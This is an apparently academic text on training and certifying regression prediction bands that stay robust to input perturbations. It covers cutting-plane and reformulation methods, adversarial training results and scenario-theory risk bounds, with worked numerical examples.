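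Gorissen and den Hertog timed searches for the worst case of a sum of terms, each the largest of several linear functions. The total absolute error of a model with several outputs has this form. With 50 terms of three functions each and a 50-dimensional box of perturbations, a mixed-integer solver found the worst case in less than a minute. Trying every combination of one function per term would require solving 3⁵⁰ linear problems, which would take about nine billion years at the 150 million per minute they measured. With 20 terms of two functions each and an ellipsoid instead of a box, the solver took seven seconds and enumeration was 32 times faster.

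The search for the worst perturbation is the slowest step in the method, but it needn't be exact in every round. Any perturbation that violates its constraint strengthens the finite program, even if it isn't the worst one. A quick search is therefore enough while it still finds violations, and the exact search is needed only when the quick one finds none.

A local search, such as gradient ascent from one starting point, can't replace that last exact search. For the cubic f(u) = 20u³ − 1.8u used earlier, with a data point at u = 0 and y = 0, suppose the input can now change by up to 0.4. The absolute residual has a small peak of 0.208 at inputs of ±0.173 and reaches 0.56 at the ends. Gradient ascent from almost any start between −0.3 and 0.3 stops at the small peak. A band of half-width 0.25 would therefore pass the local search, even though it fails at every allowed input beyond about ±0.354.

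Restarts help in one dimension. A random start misses the ends with probability 3/4, so 20 starts all miss them only 0.3 percent of the time. But if finding the worst case required a start in the correct quarter of the range for each of ten inputs, only about one start in a million would succeed. The perturbations that a local search finds are still valid, and so is the lower bound, but the search no longer gives a valid upper bound and so cannot guarantee robustness.

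A relaxed search can overestimate the worst residual but never underestimate it, so a band that passes the test must be robust. For the cubic, bounding the two terms separately gives 1.28 + 0.72 = 2.0, while the actual worst residual is 0.56. Splitting the range into eight equal pieces and bounding the terms on each lowers the estimate to 0.74, and using 80 pieces lowers it to 0.58. With eight pieces, a band of half-width 0.6 fails the test even though it contains the whole curve, and widening it to 0.74 would make it wider than necessary.

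The buffers for curved predictors can serve the same purpose. In the training program, each cover point adds a constraint, so the cover has to be coarse and the buffer large. A search only has to evaluate the curve at the cover points, so it can use a finer cover. With 500 data points and 1,000 cover points per region, the search makes half a million evaluations without adding constraints for them, and the buffer becomes negligible for a smooth kernel with one input variable.

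### Cutting planes or an exact form

When an exact reformulation exists, both methods give the same answer, so the choice between them depends on speed. Researchers have compared them on general robust programs, such as planning and investment problems, but not on robust regression. Gorissen and den Hertog fit a line by least absolute deviations to inputs with measurement error, but they compare only exact and conservative reformulations.

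Which method is faster depends on the problem. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) found that generating constraints was up to 100 times faster than reformulation for robust linear programs in which a budget limits the total uncertainty. Dunning, Lubin and Bertsimas (2015) did not confirm a general advantage in their broader comparison, *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*. Neither method dominated for polyhedral regions. For ellipsoids, reformulation was better for linear programs, but neither method was clearly better when some unknowns had to be integers. They suggest running both methods in parallel and stopping when either finishes, which can cut the running time to 50–75 percent of a single method's.

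Wiebe and Misener (2021) used ROmodel, a software package that offers both methods, to solve 30 instances of each problem with different region sizes. The table gives their median solve times in milliseconds.

| Problem | Region | Reformulation | Cutting planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Polyhedron | 54 | 272 |
| Knapsack | Ellipsoid | 50 | 183 |
| Portfolio | Polyhedron | 50 | 276 |
| Portfolio | Ellipsoid | 49 | 1,659 |
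| Pooling | Polyhedron | 74 | 329 |
| Pooling | Ellipsoid | 638 | 331 |
| Facility location | Polyhedron | 261 | 13,353 |
| Facility location | Ellipsoid | Not solved in 10 minutes | 31,275 |

Reformulation was usually faster. One exception was pooling, a non-convex problem about blending materials, where an ellipsoid adds another nonlinear term to an already hard problem.

Marousi and Charitopoulos also tested pooling problems and got a different result. Under ellipsoidal uncertainty, reformulation solved 92 percent of 60 instances within an hour, most of them in less than a second, while the cutting-plane solver PyROS solved 90 percent. Under polyhedral uncertainty, reformulation solved 100 percent and PyROS 40 percent. Ingredient quality was uncertain in these tests, whereas product demand was uncertain in Wiebe and Misener's, so either method can do better on the same class of problem.

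Their algorithm combines cutting planes with a branching search over the unknowns. It adds every violated constraint it finds, whereas PyROS adds only the worst. On the largest of the four problems for which they give times, their algorithm added 37 constraints and took 30 seconds, while PyROS added 17 and took 206 seconds. They attribute part of the difference to the number of constraints added per round, though the two methods also used different solvers. Reformulation took 0.3 seconds on the same problem.

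These results support the exact form for a linear band over an ellipsoid. The choice is less clear for polyhedral regions with many faces, so it makes sense to try both there.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to neural networks but approximates both steps. For each small batch of data, the program uses gradient ascent to search for a perturbation of each input that gives a high loss. It steps in the direction that increases the loss, moves the result back into A if it has left, and repeats this a few times. It then takes one gradient step on the weights using the perturbed inputs and discards the perturbations.

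Discarding the perturbations doesn't cause the endless alternation of the earlier example, because the weights move only slightly between searches. For a convex model with an exact search, this is a standard subgradient method, which converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. But the method never solves a finite program to optimality, so it produces no lower bound. With a local search, it produces no upper bound either, and training stops when time runs out or performance on held-out data stops improving.

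Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, explain why gradient methods are less reliable for finding perturbations than for training the weights. A network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, which makes good solutions easy to reach. The search for a perturbation has only one variable per input coordinate, so it lacks this advantage.

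Their experiments show that a single gradient step can be too weak a search for training perturbations. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) on perturbations found this way. It classified 98.1 percent of test images correctly under a one-step attack, but only 13.0 percent under a ten-step attack within the same region. Training with several steps raised accuracy under the ten-step attack to 93.1 percent. This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger search might find more errors.

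### From a worst point to a distribution

Robey and colleagues also propose a way to train without finding the worst perturbation. They give each data point a variable tᵢ and require its loss to be at most tᵢ for every perturbation in A. Minimizing the sum of the tᵢ under these constraints is the robust training problem, written as a semi-infinite program.

Duality attaches a price λᵢ(δ) ≥ 0 to each constraint and adds the priced violations to the objective:

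Σᵢ tᵢ + Σᵢ ∫ λᵢ(δ)(lossᵢ(δ) − tᵢ) dδ.

The variable tᵢ appears here with the coefficient 1 − ∫λᵢ(δ)dδ. Unless this is zero, the minimum over tᵢ is minus infinity. The multipliers for each data point must therefore integrate to 1, which makes λᵢ a probability distribution over perturbations. The remaining expression is the average loss under that distribution, and the adversary chooses the distribution that maximizes it. Random data augmentation is the special case in which the distribution is fixed in advance, and that distribution usually doesn't maximize the average loss.

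The band's finite program has similar Lagrange multipliers. Since each unit of slack adds ρ to the objective, the multipliers for the M copies of one data point add up to at most ρ, and when γ is positive, the multipliers for all data points add up to 1. The multipliers for each data point outside the band add up to exactly ρ, which again shows that at most 1/ρ data points can lie outside it. An exchange method can drop perturbations whose multipliers are zero.

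For the full region, Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the adversary's distribution. Its density is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold μ, and is zero where the loss is below μ. They conclude that finding the worst perturbation isn't essential.

This conclusion is too strong for a band that has to contain every perturbation. Any distribution spread over perturbations with different losses has an average loss below the maximum. In the instrument example from the start, the residual rises linearly from 0.55 to 1.45 as the error goes from 0.3 to −0.3. A density proportional to the residual, which is the approximation they use in practice, gives an average residual of only 1.07. With μ = 1.15, the average is 1.35. It comes within 0.01 of the worst case only when μ reaches 1.42, which confines the distribution to errors within 0.02 of the worst one. Sampling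 from such a narrow distribution is about as hard as finding the worst perturbation.

For models that are linear in the parameters but nonlinear in the input, such as kernel models, the worst-case training problem is already convex in the parameters when the loss is convex. The paper says its result makes training convex for these models, but the new form only replaces the maximum over perturbations with a sampling problem that changes whenever the weights change.

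DALE searches for perturbations by gradient ascent with random noise added at each step, which becomes ordinary gradient ascent as the noise goes to zero. It also sets a limit on the ordinary loss and adjusts the weight of that loss during training until the model meets the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one version classified 85.0 percent of clean images correctly and 50.1 percent under a 20-step attack that could change each colour value by 8 out of 255. Standard adversarial training reached 83.8 and 48.1 percent, and ordinary training 94.0 and 0.01 percent. These were strong results in 2021, but the gain over standard adversarial training was small, and part of it came from the adjustable weight. With the same noisy search but a fixed weight, accuracy under attack was at most 49.5 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for the most robust version with an adjusted weight.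 The authors conclude that the method's strong robustness relies on this adjustment, although the fixed-weight version did better on clean images, with 86.4 percent against 82.1.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) later recast adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the adversary maximizes a different objective from the one the model minimizes. Separate objectives make sense in classification because training minimizes a smooth loss, while the error that matters is a wrong label. They are less necessary for a band, since the absolute residual determines both the slack penalty and whether a point is inside.

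None of these experiments involves regression. The closest evidence for regression is the 2025 Abalone test by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which kernel models trained directly on perturbed inputs barely outperformed ordinary ridge regression under attack. Results on image classifiers are therefore only weak evidence that approximate search will work well for a regression band.

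## Checking the trained predictor against the full region

The finite program constrains the band only at the chosen perturbations, but the user needs to know how well the band performs over all of A. The user first tests whether the whole region around each training point lies inside the trained band. The number of failures, corrected for overfitting, then gives a bound on how often the region around a new data point will fail the same test. This bound is valid even if Â is a crude approximation of A.

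### Testing a linear band

A data point's clearance is its signed distance to the nearest edge of the band, negative if the point is outside. For a linear band, the exact form gives a clearance of (γ − |e|)/‖(w, −1)‖*. A ball of radius r centered at the point fits inside the band when the clearance is at least r.

In the earlier example with weights (2, 2) and a half-width of 2, the clearance is 0.33 for the Euclidean ball, 0.2 for the box and 0.5 for the ℓ1 ball, so only the box extends outside the band at r = 0.3. If A is not a ball, the check is to compute the worst-case residual from the exact formulas and compare it with γ.

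The clearance does not depend on r, so one pass over the training data tests every radius. The number of regions that leave the band at radius r is the number of clearances below r. If the radius varies between data points, dividing each clearance by that point's radius gives the factor by which the region could grow before it reached the edge of the band.

### Testing a curved band

Campi and colleagues compute the clearance with two searches, one for the closest point on or above the band's upper edge and one for the closest point on or below its lower edge. The clearance is the shorter of the two distances. Both searches are convex problems if the band is linear, but they may not be if it is curved, and a search can then stop at a local minimum.

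This example again uses the cubic f(u) = 20u³ − 1.8u, with a data point at u = 0 and y = 0, a half-width of 0.15 and input changes of up to 0.3. The data point is above the upper edge when f is below −0.15, which happens for changes between 0.092 and 0.243 and for changes below −0.335. A search that starts at −0.4 stops at −0.335, and the mirror-image search for the lower edge can fail in the same way. If both searches fail, the test would return a clearance of 0.335 and pass the region, although the true clearance is 0.092.

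Sums of squares avoid this problem if the edges are polynomials. Let g(δ, ε) be the vertical distance from the perturbed point to one edge, and let A be a Euclidean ball of radius r. The solver looks for two polynomials s₀ and s₁, each a sum of squares, such that

g(δ, ε) = s₀(δ, ε) + s₁(δ, ε)·(r² − ‖δ‖² − ε²).

The right-hand side can't be negative inside the ball, so the region doesn't cross that edge. Since the coefficients of f are fixed after training, finding s₀ and s₁ takes one small semidefinite program per data point and edge. Campi and colleagues suggest sums of squares for bands built from Bernstein polynomials, and in an application to flight data they computed the true clearances for a fourth-degree polynomial. With several inputs, the solver may fail to find s₀ and s₁ even though the region lies inside the band.

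A Gaussian kernel isn't a polynomial, so the usual fallback is a grid, which can miss violations between its points.

Adding the buffer for curved predictors gives the test three outcomes. If the residual at any grid point exceeds γ, part of the region lies outside the band. If every residual plus the buffer is at most γ, the whole region lies inside. Otherwise, the test is undecided. With σ = 2, ‖f‖ = 10 and 51 grid inputs across a disc of radius 0.05, the buffer is about 0.007. The test is then undecided only for data points whose largest grid residual is between about γ − 0.007 and γ, and a finer grid can settle most of those.

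### Adversarial complexity

The adversarial complexity is the number of training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

1. Some perturbation in A falls outside the band.
2. Some chosen perturbation lies exactly on the edge of the band.
3. Some chosen perturbation falls outside the band.

The third condition matters only if Â has points outside A, because otherwise the first one covers it. A data point that meets several conditions counts once.

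For example, suppose a trained linear band has slope 1 and half-width 0.5, and A is a disc of radius 0.1. The table compares the five-point set with the version whose outer points lie at 1.5 times the radius.

| Ordinary residual | Worst over the disc | Worst at five points | Counted? | Worst at inflated points | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.400 | No | 0.450 | No |
| 0.350 | 0.491 | 0.450 | No | 0.500 | Yes, on the edge |
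| 0.355 | 0.496 | 0.455 | No | 0.505 | Yes, chosen point outside |
| 0.380 | 0.521 | 0.480 | Yes, disc leaves | 0.530 | Yes |

In the last row, the five-point program has no violation at this data point, but the full disc extends beyond the band. In the two middle rows, the inflated set adds to the count data points whose discs are entirely inside the band.

### Why points on the edge count

The number of failures alone understates how often the band will fail, because training fits the band to the data on which the failures are counted. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, attribute this bias to optimization pushing the solution against the constraints.

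The size of the effect can be seen when the slope is fixed at zero and ρ is large enough that the band is just wide enough to contain all N outputs. No training point is outside this flat band, but a new output falls outside whenever it is the highest or lowest of all N + 1 outputs. By symmetry, this has probability 2/(N + 1), where the 2 is the number of training points that touch the band's edges.

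The same argument works for other bands. Suppose we draw N + 1 data points and train a band on the first N. The last point falls outside this band exactly when adding it to the training data changes the result, which means that the result of training on all N + 1 points depends on it. Every point is equally likely to be the last one, so the average risk equals the average number of points on which that result depends, divided by N + 1.

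Removing a data point strictly inside the band doesn't change the result, since its constraints aren't tight and the program is convex. If the outputs have a continuous distribution, removing a data point on the edge almost surely does change the band. For the band to stay the same, the band trained only on the other points would need to have its edge exactly at one of the removed point's chosen perturbations, which has probability zero.

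In the remaining case, a data point's chosen perturbations are all inside the band but its full region isn't. Training never used the part of the region outside the band, so removing this point leaves the band unchanged. Campi and colleagues therefore define the training result as the band plus a list of the training points that fail. Removing a failing point now shortens the list, so the result depends on that point. This lets them train on Â and still assess the risk for A.

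### The risk bounds

The argument so far concerns averages, while a user has one training set and one trained band. Campi and colleagues prove bounds for that band. Let s be its adversarial complexity and let β be a small number chosen by the user. Their Theorem 1 covers the case where Â lies inside A. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the training set,

ε̲(s) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε̄(s).

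Theorem 2 allows Â to have points outside A and gives only the upper bound. Neither theorem uses test data or knowledge of the distribution. Setting A = {0} gives a bound on the ordinary risk, the chance that an unperturbed new point falls outside the band.

The two functions come from one equation in an unknown t. For a complexity k below N, it is

C(N, k)·t^(N−k) = (β/2N)·S₁ + (β/6N)·S₂,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of N items. S₁ is the sum of C(i, k)·t^(i−k) for i from k to N − 1, and S₂ is the sum of the same terms for i from N + 1 to 4N. The equation has two nonnegative solutions. The upper bound ε̄(k) is 1 minus the smaller solution, and the lower bound ε̲(k) is 1 minus the larger one, or zero if that is negative. If k = N, the upper bound is 1. A computer can find the solutions by repeatedly halving an interval.

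Theorem 2 gives no lower bound on the adversarial risk because its proof uses the probability that a new data point has a perturbation, in either A or Â, that falls outside the band. This probability equals the adversarial risk when Â lies inside A. Otherwise the adversarial risk can be much smaller, for instance if only points of Â far outside A leave the band.

Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, recover a lower bound in some of these cases. They separate the design requirement from one that the user checks afterwards. For a band, the design requirement is that the chosen perturbations fit, and the later check is whether the full region fits. The chance that at least one requirement fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. Subtracting an upper bound on the risk for Â from the lower bound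 on the combined risk therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, with confidence 1 − 2β. In a controller design with 2,000 samples, this gave a lower bound of 6.71 − 1.64 = 5.07 percent, and the upper bound was 13.56 percent. If few regions leave the band, the difference is negative and the lower bound is no help.

#### A complexity of 7 among 500 points

For N = 500, β = 0.0001 and k = 7, both sides of the equation are about 1,200 at t = 0.945, so the upper bound on the adversarial risk is 0.055. The lower bound is zero.

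Campi and colleagues also give an explicit formula that is easier to evaluate:

ε̄(k) ≤ k/N + (2√(k + 1)/N)·(√ln(k + 1) + 4 + √ln(1/β)) + ln(1/β)/N.

The three terms are 0.014, 0.096 and 0.018, which add up to 0.128, more than twice the value from the equation. The formula shows how the bound behaves as N grows, but the equation is the one to use for an actual band.

The bound of 0.055 is about four times the observed fraction, 7/500 = 0.014. Most of the difference comes from the high confidence and the small sample rather than from reusing the training data. If 7 of 500 separate test points had failed, the standard binomial bound at the same confidence would be about 0.045. Raising the confidence further by cutting β by a factor of 100 increases the bound only to 0.067.

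### Inexact tests and numerical tolerance

Both bounds increase with the complexity, so overcounting it still gives a valid upper bound, as Carè and colleagues point out for their version, and undercounting it gives a valid lower bound.

The count for the upper bound should therefore include every data point that the test has not proved to be inside. The count for the lower bound should include only those with a proven violation or a chosen perturbation that is certainly on the edge. A plain grid or a local search finds only some of the violations, so its count supports the lower bound but not the upper one. Campi and colleagues say that grids are often effective, which is reasonable for an approximate check, but the theorem then no longer guarantees the upper bound. When the complexity is around 7, each missed data point makes the upper bound too low by 0.003 to 0.004.

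Edge points raise a similar problem because a solver has finite precision. A chosen perturbation that should be exactly on the edge might have a residual of γ − 10⁻⁹, and a test for equality would miss it. To avoid this, one can count a data point if its largest residual over Â is at least γ minus a tolerance somewhat larger than the solver's error. It helps to try a few tolerances. If the count changes a lot, either the solver needs more precision or many data points really are close to the edge, and the larger count is the safe one for the upper bound.

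The Lagrange multipliers provide a check on the complexity count. Carè and colleagues used them to identify the eight tight constraints in their controller example. For the band, the multipliers add up to 1 when γ is positive, and each data point outside the band contributes ρ. In the synthetic example with ρ = 0.05, the ordinarily trained band had a complexity of 21. The 19 points outside it contribute 0.95, and the two points on its edge share the remaining 0.05. If the multipliers of the points identified as outside or on the edge don't add up to 1, some are missing from the count.

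The weights w are always unique, but some programs have several optimal bands, and the theorems require a fixed rule for choosing among them. Campi and colleagues take the smallest γ and then the offset b with the smallest absolute value.

### Conditions on the data

The training points must be independent draws from one distribution, and the adversarial risk refers to new draws from that same distribution. Measurements taken in sequence are rarely independent. For their flight application, Campi and colleagues picked 1,350 of 36,006 measurements at random so that the sample would be approximately independent. But those measurements came from 12 flights, so the bound applies to further measurements from those flights, not to measurements from other flights.

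**No accumulation on the edge.** For any fixed band, the probability that a new data point has a chosen perturbation exactly on the edge must be zero. This holds if the output has a continuous distribution given the inputs. Whole-number outputs and class labels don't meet this condition, which is why the theory needs extra work for classifiers. With whole-number outputs, many data points can share the same edge, so removing one may not change the band.

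The upper bound doesn't require this condition. Carè and colleagues use an equation with a single sum, (β/N)·S₁ = C(N, k)·t^(N−k), and their result holds even when data accumulate. In that case, the complexity is the size of the smallest set of training points that reproduces the training result. The points on the edge or in violation together reproduce it, so counting all of them may overstate the complexity but can't understate it. For N = 500, β = 0.0001 and k = 7, the equation gives 0.053, slightly below the earlier 0.055 because it provides only an upper bound.

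Both A and Â may vary between data points, but a fixed rule has to produce each point's perturbations from that point alone.

### Perturbations chosen during training

The cutting-plane algorithm breaks the last condition because it chooses perturbations using bands trained on all the data. Whether this matters depends on three properties that the theory requires of a training method, which Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) state in general form in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*. The result must not depend on the order of the data, must stay the same when data points that already fit are added, and must change when a point that doesn't fit is added.

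A fixed rule for Â has all three properties. A data point that fits adds only constraints that the optimum already satisfies, and one that doesn't fit changes either the band or the list of failing points.

Cutting planes also have these properties if the algorithm runs until the band is optimal for the full region. The result is then the optimum of a convex program that depends only on the data and A, not on the path the algorithm took. Campi and Garatti's theory applies directly, with the worst-case residual Rᵢ in place of the ordinary residual, and the complexity is the number of data points with Rᵢ ≥ γ. The same holds for a band trained with an exact reformulation.

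If the algorithm stops early, a new data point that fits comfortably inside the final band can still change the result. The point might violate the band from an early round, in which case the algorithm would add a perturbation for it, and later rounds could then lead to a different stopping point. The earlier two-point example shows that a tolerance can let the algorithm stop well away from the optimal slope. The bounds may still be roughly right in such cases, but the theorems don't guarantee them.

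One solution is to split the data, using one part to train a pilot band and choose perturbations, and the other for the final training and the count. The perturbations can differ between data points, for example by including each point's worst perturbation under the pilot band. The rule for choosing them doesn't depend on the second part, so the theorems apply with N equal to the size of that part. The earlier suggestion of adding two perturbations along an ordinary fit's direction needs the same precaution.

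To compare several sets Â on the same data, a user can compute each bound with β/h, where h is the number of sets. If the choice of sets doesn't depend on the data, all h bounds hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − β.

For neural networks trained by approximate search, the convexity assumption fails as well. It is then simpler to use a held-out test set and apply the binomial bound to the fraction of test points whose regions leave the band, although testing containment is still as hard as before.

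### Data from a shifted distribution

Adversarial risk can also bound ordinary risk when new data come from a different distribution than the training data, as when a model trained in a simulator is deployed. Campi and colleagues measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and assume that this distance is at most μ.

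If probability moves by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/R of it can move farther than R. Everything else ends up within R of where it started. When one of these nearby points falls outside the band, the original point has a perturbation of length at most R that falls outside, so it counts toward the adversarial risk for a ball of radius R. Hence

risk under the shifted distribution ≤ adversarial risk for radius R + μ/R.

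Replacing the adversarial risk with ε̄(s) gives a bound that the user can compute and that holds with confidence 1 − β. For instance, if a band trained on 500 points has a complexity of 7 for R = 0.05, and μ is 0.001, the bound is 0.055 + 0.02 = 0.075. The user has to supply μ and can't confirm it from the training data.

R is a free parameter of the analysis and needn't match the region used in training. A larger R lowers μ/R but raises the complexity, so it makes sense to try several values and divide β by the number tried. The clearances already give the number of failing regions for every R.

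Campi and colleagues illustrate the bound with a convex hull instead of a band. They drew 500 points uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and used their hull as the predicted region, so the risk is the chance that a new point falls outside the hull. With μ = 0.001, 99.9 percent confidence and 30 values of R, the lowest bound was 0.2088, at R = 0.023. This is the sum of μ/R, which is 0.043, and the bound on the adversarial risk.

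They compared the bound with two shifts that use up the whole allowance μ:

- Moving the probability in a thin outer ring of the disc to the disc's boundary gives a risk of 0.0719. Part of this movement is wasted, because some of the ring was outside the hull anyway.
- Moving only the probability just inside the hull to just outside it gives 0.1178. This shift depends on the trained hull, which the bound allows.

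The bound is 1.8 times the larger of these risks. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the two risks were 0.0259 and 0.0374 and the bound was 0.0662, again 1.8 times the larger risk. The bound is tighter than these ratios suggest if the true worst shift is more harmful than either construction, which it may be. The bound also has to hold for every distribution, while the example uses only the uniform one.

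Other work on shifted distributions bounds the average loss instead of the chance of an error. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) starts from the known result that if the loss changes by at most L times the distance a data point moves, a shift of μ raises the average loss by at most Lμ. No smaller bound holds in general for linear models. For the linear band, the average slack would rise by at most μ‖(w, −1)‖*, which limits how far points fall outside the band on average but not how many do. Chu replaces L with a concave curve that lies above the greatest increase in loss that a move of each length can cause, which also covers losses with no finite L. But the error rate uses a loss that jumps from 0 inside the band to 1 outside it. If even one training point touches the edge, an arbitrarily small move can cause the full jump, so the certificate for the error rate is no better than 1. The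 μ/R bound avoids this by counting the edge points, so a single one does not determine the result.

### Origins and recent work

The theory comes from the scenario approach to randomly sampled constraints, which control engineering researchers introduced in the mid-2000s. The sample here consists of the N data points, each with its own group of constraints, whereas the sample in the earlier sampled-perturbation bounds consists of the perturbations.

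Campi and Garatti extended the approach to programs with slack. They minimize a convex cost plus ρ times the sum of the slacks, and they define complexity as the number of tight constraints plus the number of violated ones. Campi and colleagues used the same two risk-bounding functions and the same support vector regression program in 2025. As N grows, both bounds approach k/N. Campi and colleagues added the option to train on one region and assess another. Their theorem reduces to Campi and Garatti's if A and Â both contain only zero.

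Garatti and colleagues extend the theory to decisions that must satisfy several criteria, each with its own data set. An example would be a single band for several instruments, each with its own perturbation region. The user may want to know the risk for each instrument and the chance that at least one fails. Adding up separate bounds on the risks allows for every risk being at its upper limit at once. Garatti and colleagues bound the risks jointly, which rules out some combinations of high risks and gives a much tighter bound on the chance of any failure.

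Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, object that computing the complexity typically takes time exponential in N and that the bounds are conservative even when the complexity is known. The first objection doesn't apply to the band predictor, whose complexity is a simple count once the containment tests are done. The second is partly valid. In the problems they analyse, the complexity is the same for every training set, and the risk follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1. For k = 7 and N = 500, the average risk is 0.014, and the risk stays below about 0.042 with 99.99 percent probability, compared with the general bound of 0.055.

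The alternative is for users who repeatedly solve similar problems, such as planning a path around moving obstacles. These users record the risk of each solution and fit a beta distribution to the recorded risks, which they use to predict how many data points the next problem needs. The same method could work for a prediction band retrained weekly on fresh data. However, each round requires an estimate of the true risk. Unless a formula is available, that estimate requires extra test data, which the complexity bounds don't need.

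## Tuning the set and measuring what it costs

Before training a robust band, the user has to choose the finite perturbation set Â and the slack penalty ρ. Geometry narrows the choice of Â, but how much extra width is worth accepting for a given amount of protection depends on the data. The user can compute the adversarial risk bound without test data, and so can train several bands on the same points and compare the results.

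### A tuning procedure

1. Fix the region A from knowledge of the errors, before training anything.
2. List the combinations of Â and ρ to try. Call their number h.
3. Train a band for each combination. Record its half-width, its solve time and its adversarial complexity over the full region A, and compute the risk bound with β/h in place of β.
4. Drop any band that another one beats on all three measures. From the rest, take the narrowest band whose risk bound is acceptable.

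The first step comes first because shrinking A nearly always lowers the bound, but only because the bound then covers smaller errors. An instrument's data sheet may give the radius. If it doesn't, calibration can supply one, such as the largest of 99 measured errors. By the same symmetry argument as for the flat band, a new error exceeds that radius with probability 1/100 if all 100 errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

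Sometimes an input is itself a prediction, such as a temperature estimated from a satellite image. Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, build a region from the loss function of the predicting model. The region contains every value whose loss relative to the prediction stays below a limit. For squared loss, it is a ball around the prediction. If separate models predict several inputs, the method divides each loss by its average, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where the models are less accurate. A guarantee on this region requires a validation set. In their synthetic tests, the radius was up to ten times smaller than other methods needed for the same guarantee. The method protects constraints in decision problems, so the tests don't show how such a region would affect the width of a regression band.

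At most 1/ρ data points can have a chosen perturbation outside the band, so values of ρ to try include 1/5, 1/20 and 1/50, which set the limit at 5, 20 and 50 points. All values above 1 give the same band, so trying one of them is enough. For Â, a sensible list starts with zero alone, which gives the ordinary band as a baseline. A few points on the edge of A and an inflated version of them come next, followed by a denser set if solve times allow.

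### Joint confidence over several candidates

Each risk bound fails for at most a fraction β of all possible training sets. The chance that at least one of h bounds fails is at most the sum of their chances, hβ, so all h bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − hβ. The user can then pick any of the bands after seeing the results. Without this correction, the choice would favour bands whose bounds happened to come out too low. Campi and colleagues use this argument to choose the radius R in their bound for shifted data, and it also applies to choosing Â and ρ.

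The correction changes the bound only slightly because the bound depends logarithmically on β. In the equation for the upper bound, t has the exponent N − k, which is 493 for 500 data points and a complexity of 7, so a tiny change in t offsets a tenfold cut in β. The table shows the bound when the joint confidence stays at 99.99 percent.

| Candidates | β for each one | Bound at complexity 7 |
|---|---|---|
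| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.055 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.061 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.072 |

The sum is also pessimistic, since similar bands tend to fail on the same training sets.

A user who adds candidates near the best one after seeing the first results can't count only the bands trained, because different data would have led to different additions. It is safer to declare a fine grid in advance and train only the promising parts. With 1,000 combinations on the grid, this raises the bound from 0.055 to 0.072, even if the user trains only a dozen bands.

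### Five bands on the synthetic data

Campi and colleagues compare five bands on the synthetic example, parts of which appeared in earlier sections. Its 500 data points follow a sinc function, a wave that fades away from the centre, with noise that depends on the input. All five bands use the same Gaussian kernel, τ and discs. Each of the ten intervals in the table uses β = 10⁻⁴, so they all hold simultaneously with at least 99.9 percent confidence.

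| ρ | Points in Â | Half-width | Discs leaving the band | Adversarial complexity | Adversarial risk | Ordinary risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Centre only | 0.3765 | 24 | 24 | 0.016 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.055 |
| 4 | Five, inside A | 0.4256 | 7 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 | At most 0.039 |
| 4 | Five, inflated by 3/2 | 0.4596 | 0 | 4 | At most 0.044 | At most 0.044 |
| 0.05 | Centre only | 0.1998 | 67 | 67 | 0.072 to 0.22 | 0.013 to 0.099 |
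| 0.05 | Five, inside A | 0.2472 | 32 | 32 | 0.025 to 0.13 | At most 0.11 |

At ρ = 4, the five points widen the band by 13 percent and halve the upper bound on the adversarial risk. Seven discs still extend outside the band. Three of them have a chosen perturbation on the band's edge, and the other four have none there. Inflating the outer points so that their hull contains the disc adds another 8 percent to the half-width and brings every disc inside the band. The upper bound falls by a further 20 percent, to 0.044.

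At ρ = 0.05, the same five points widen the band by 24 percent and lower the bound from 0.22 to 0.13. The half-width grows by 0.047, compared with 0.049 at ρ = 4, so the percentage is higher only because the ordinary band is narrower. Both increases are close to 0.05, the radius of the largest disc.

The slack penalty affects width much more than the perturbations do. With the five points inside A, lowering ρ from 4 to 0.05 reduces the half-width from 0.4256 to 0.2472, or by 42 percent. Campi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 58 percent, but that is the share of the half-width that remains. Lowering ρ also increases the number of discs leaving the band from 7 to 32 and raises the risk bound by a factor of about 2.4.

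This is why the procedure varies ρ and Â together. The robust band at ρ = 0.05 is 34 percent narrower than the ordinary band at ρ = 4, yet its adversarial risk bound is 0.13, only slightly above the ordinary band's 0.11. A user who cares mainly about perturbed data might well prefer it, but one who cares about unperturbed data might not, since the bound on the ordinary risk is 0.11 instead of 0.055. If the adversarial risk has to stay below 0.05, only the inflated set qualifies.

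Differences between small bounds deserve less weight. A band normally has at least one data point on each edge, so its complexity is normally at least 2, which gives a bound of 0.035 with 500 data points. The bounds of 0.044 and 0.055 are close to this usual minimum, and the difference between them corresponds to three data points. More data would lower the bound more than another choice of Â would. With 2,000 data points and a complexity of 4, the bound would be 0.011.

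**The experiment doesn't compare robust training with the simpler method of training an ordinary band and then widening it.** The ordinary band at ρ = 4 contains all 500 data points. If its curve is nowhere steeper than 1, a perturbation of length 0.05 can change a residual by at most 0.05 × √2 = 0.071. Widening the band to a half-width of 0.447 would then be enough to contain every disc, whereas the inflated set achieves this only at 0.4596. The post-design theory of Carè and colleagues covers the widened band if the user fixes the extra 0.071 in advance. The band's complexity would be 7, the number of data points on its edge before widening, so the risk bound would be 0.055 instead of 0.044. Robust training might still do better, perhaps by flattening the curve where the discs are large, but we can't tell by how much from the published numbers.

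### Plotting risk against the strength of the attack

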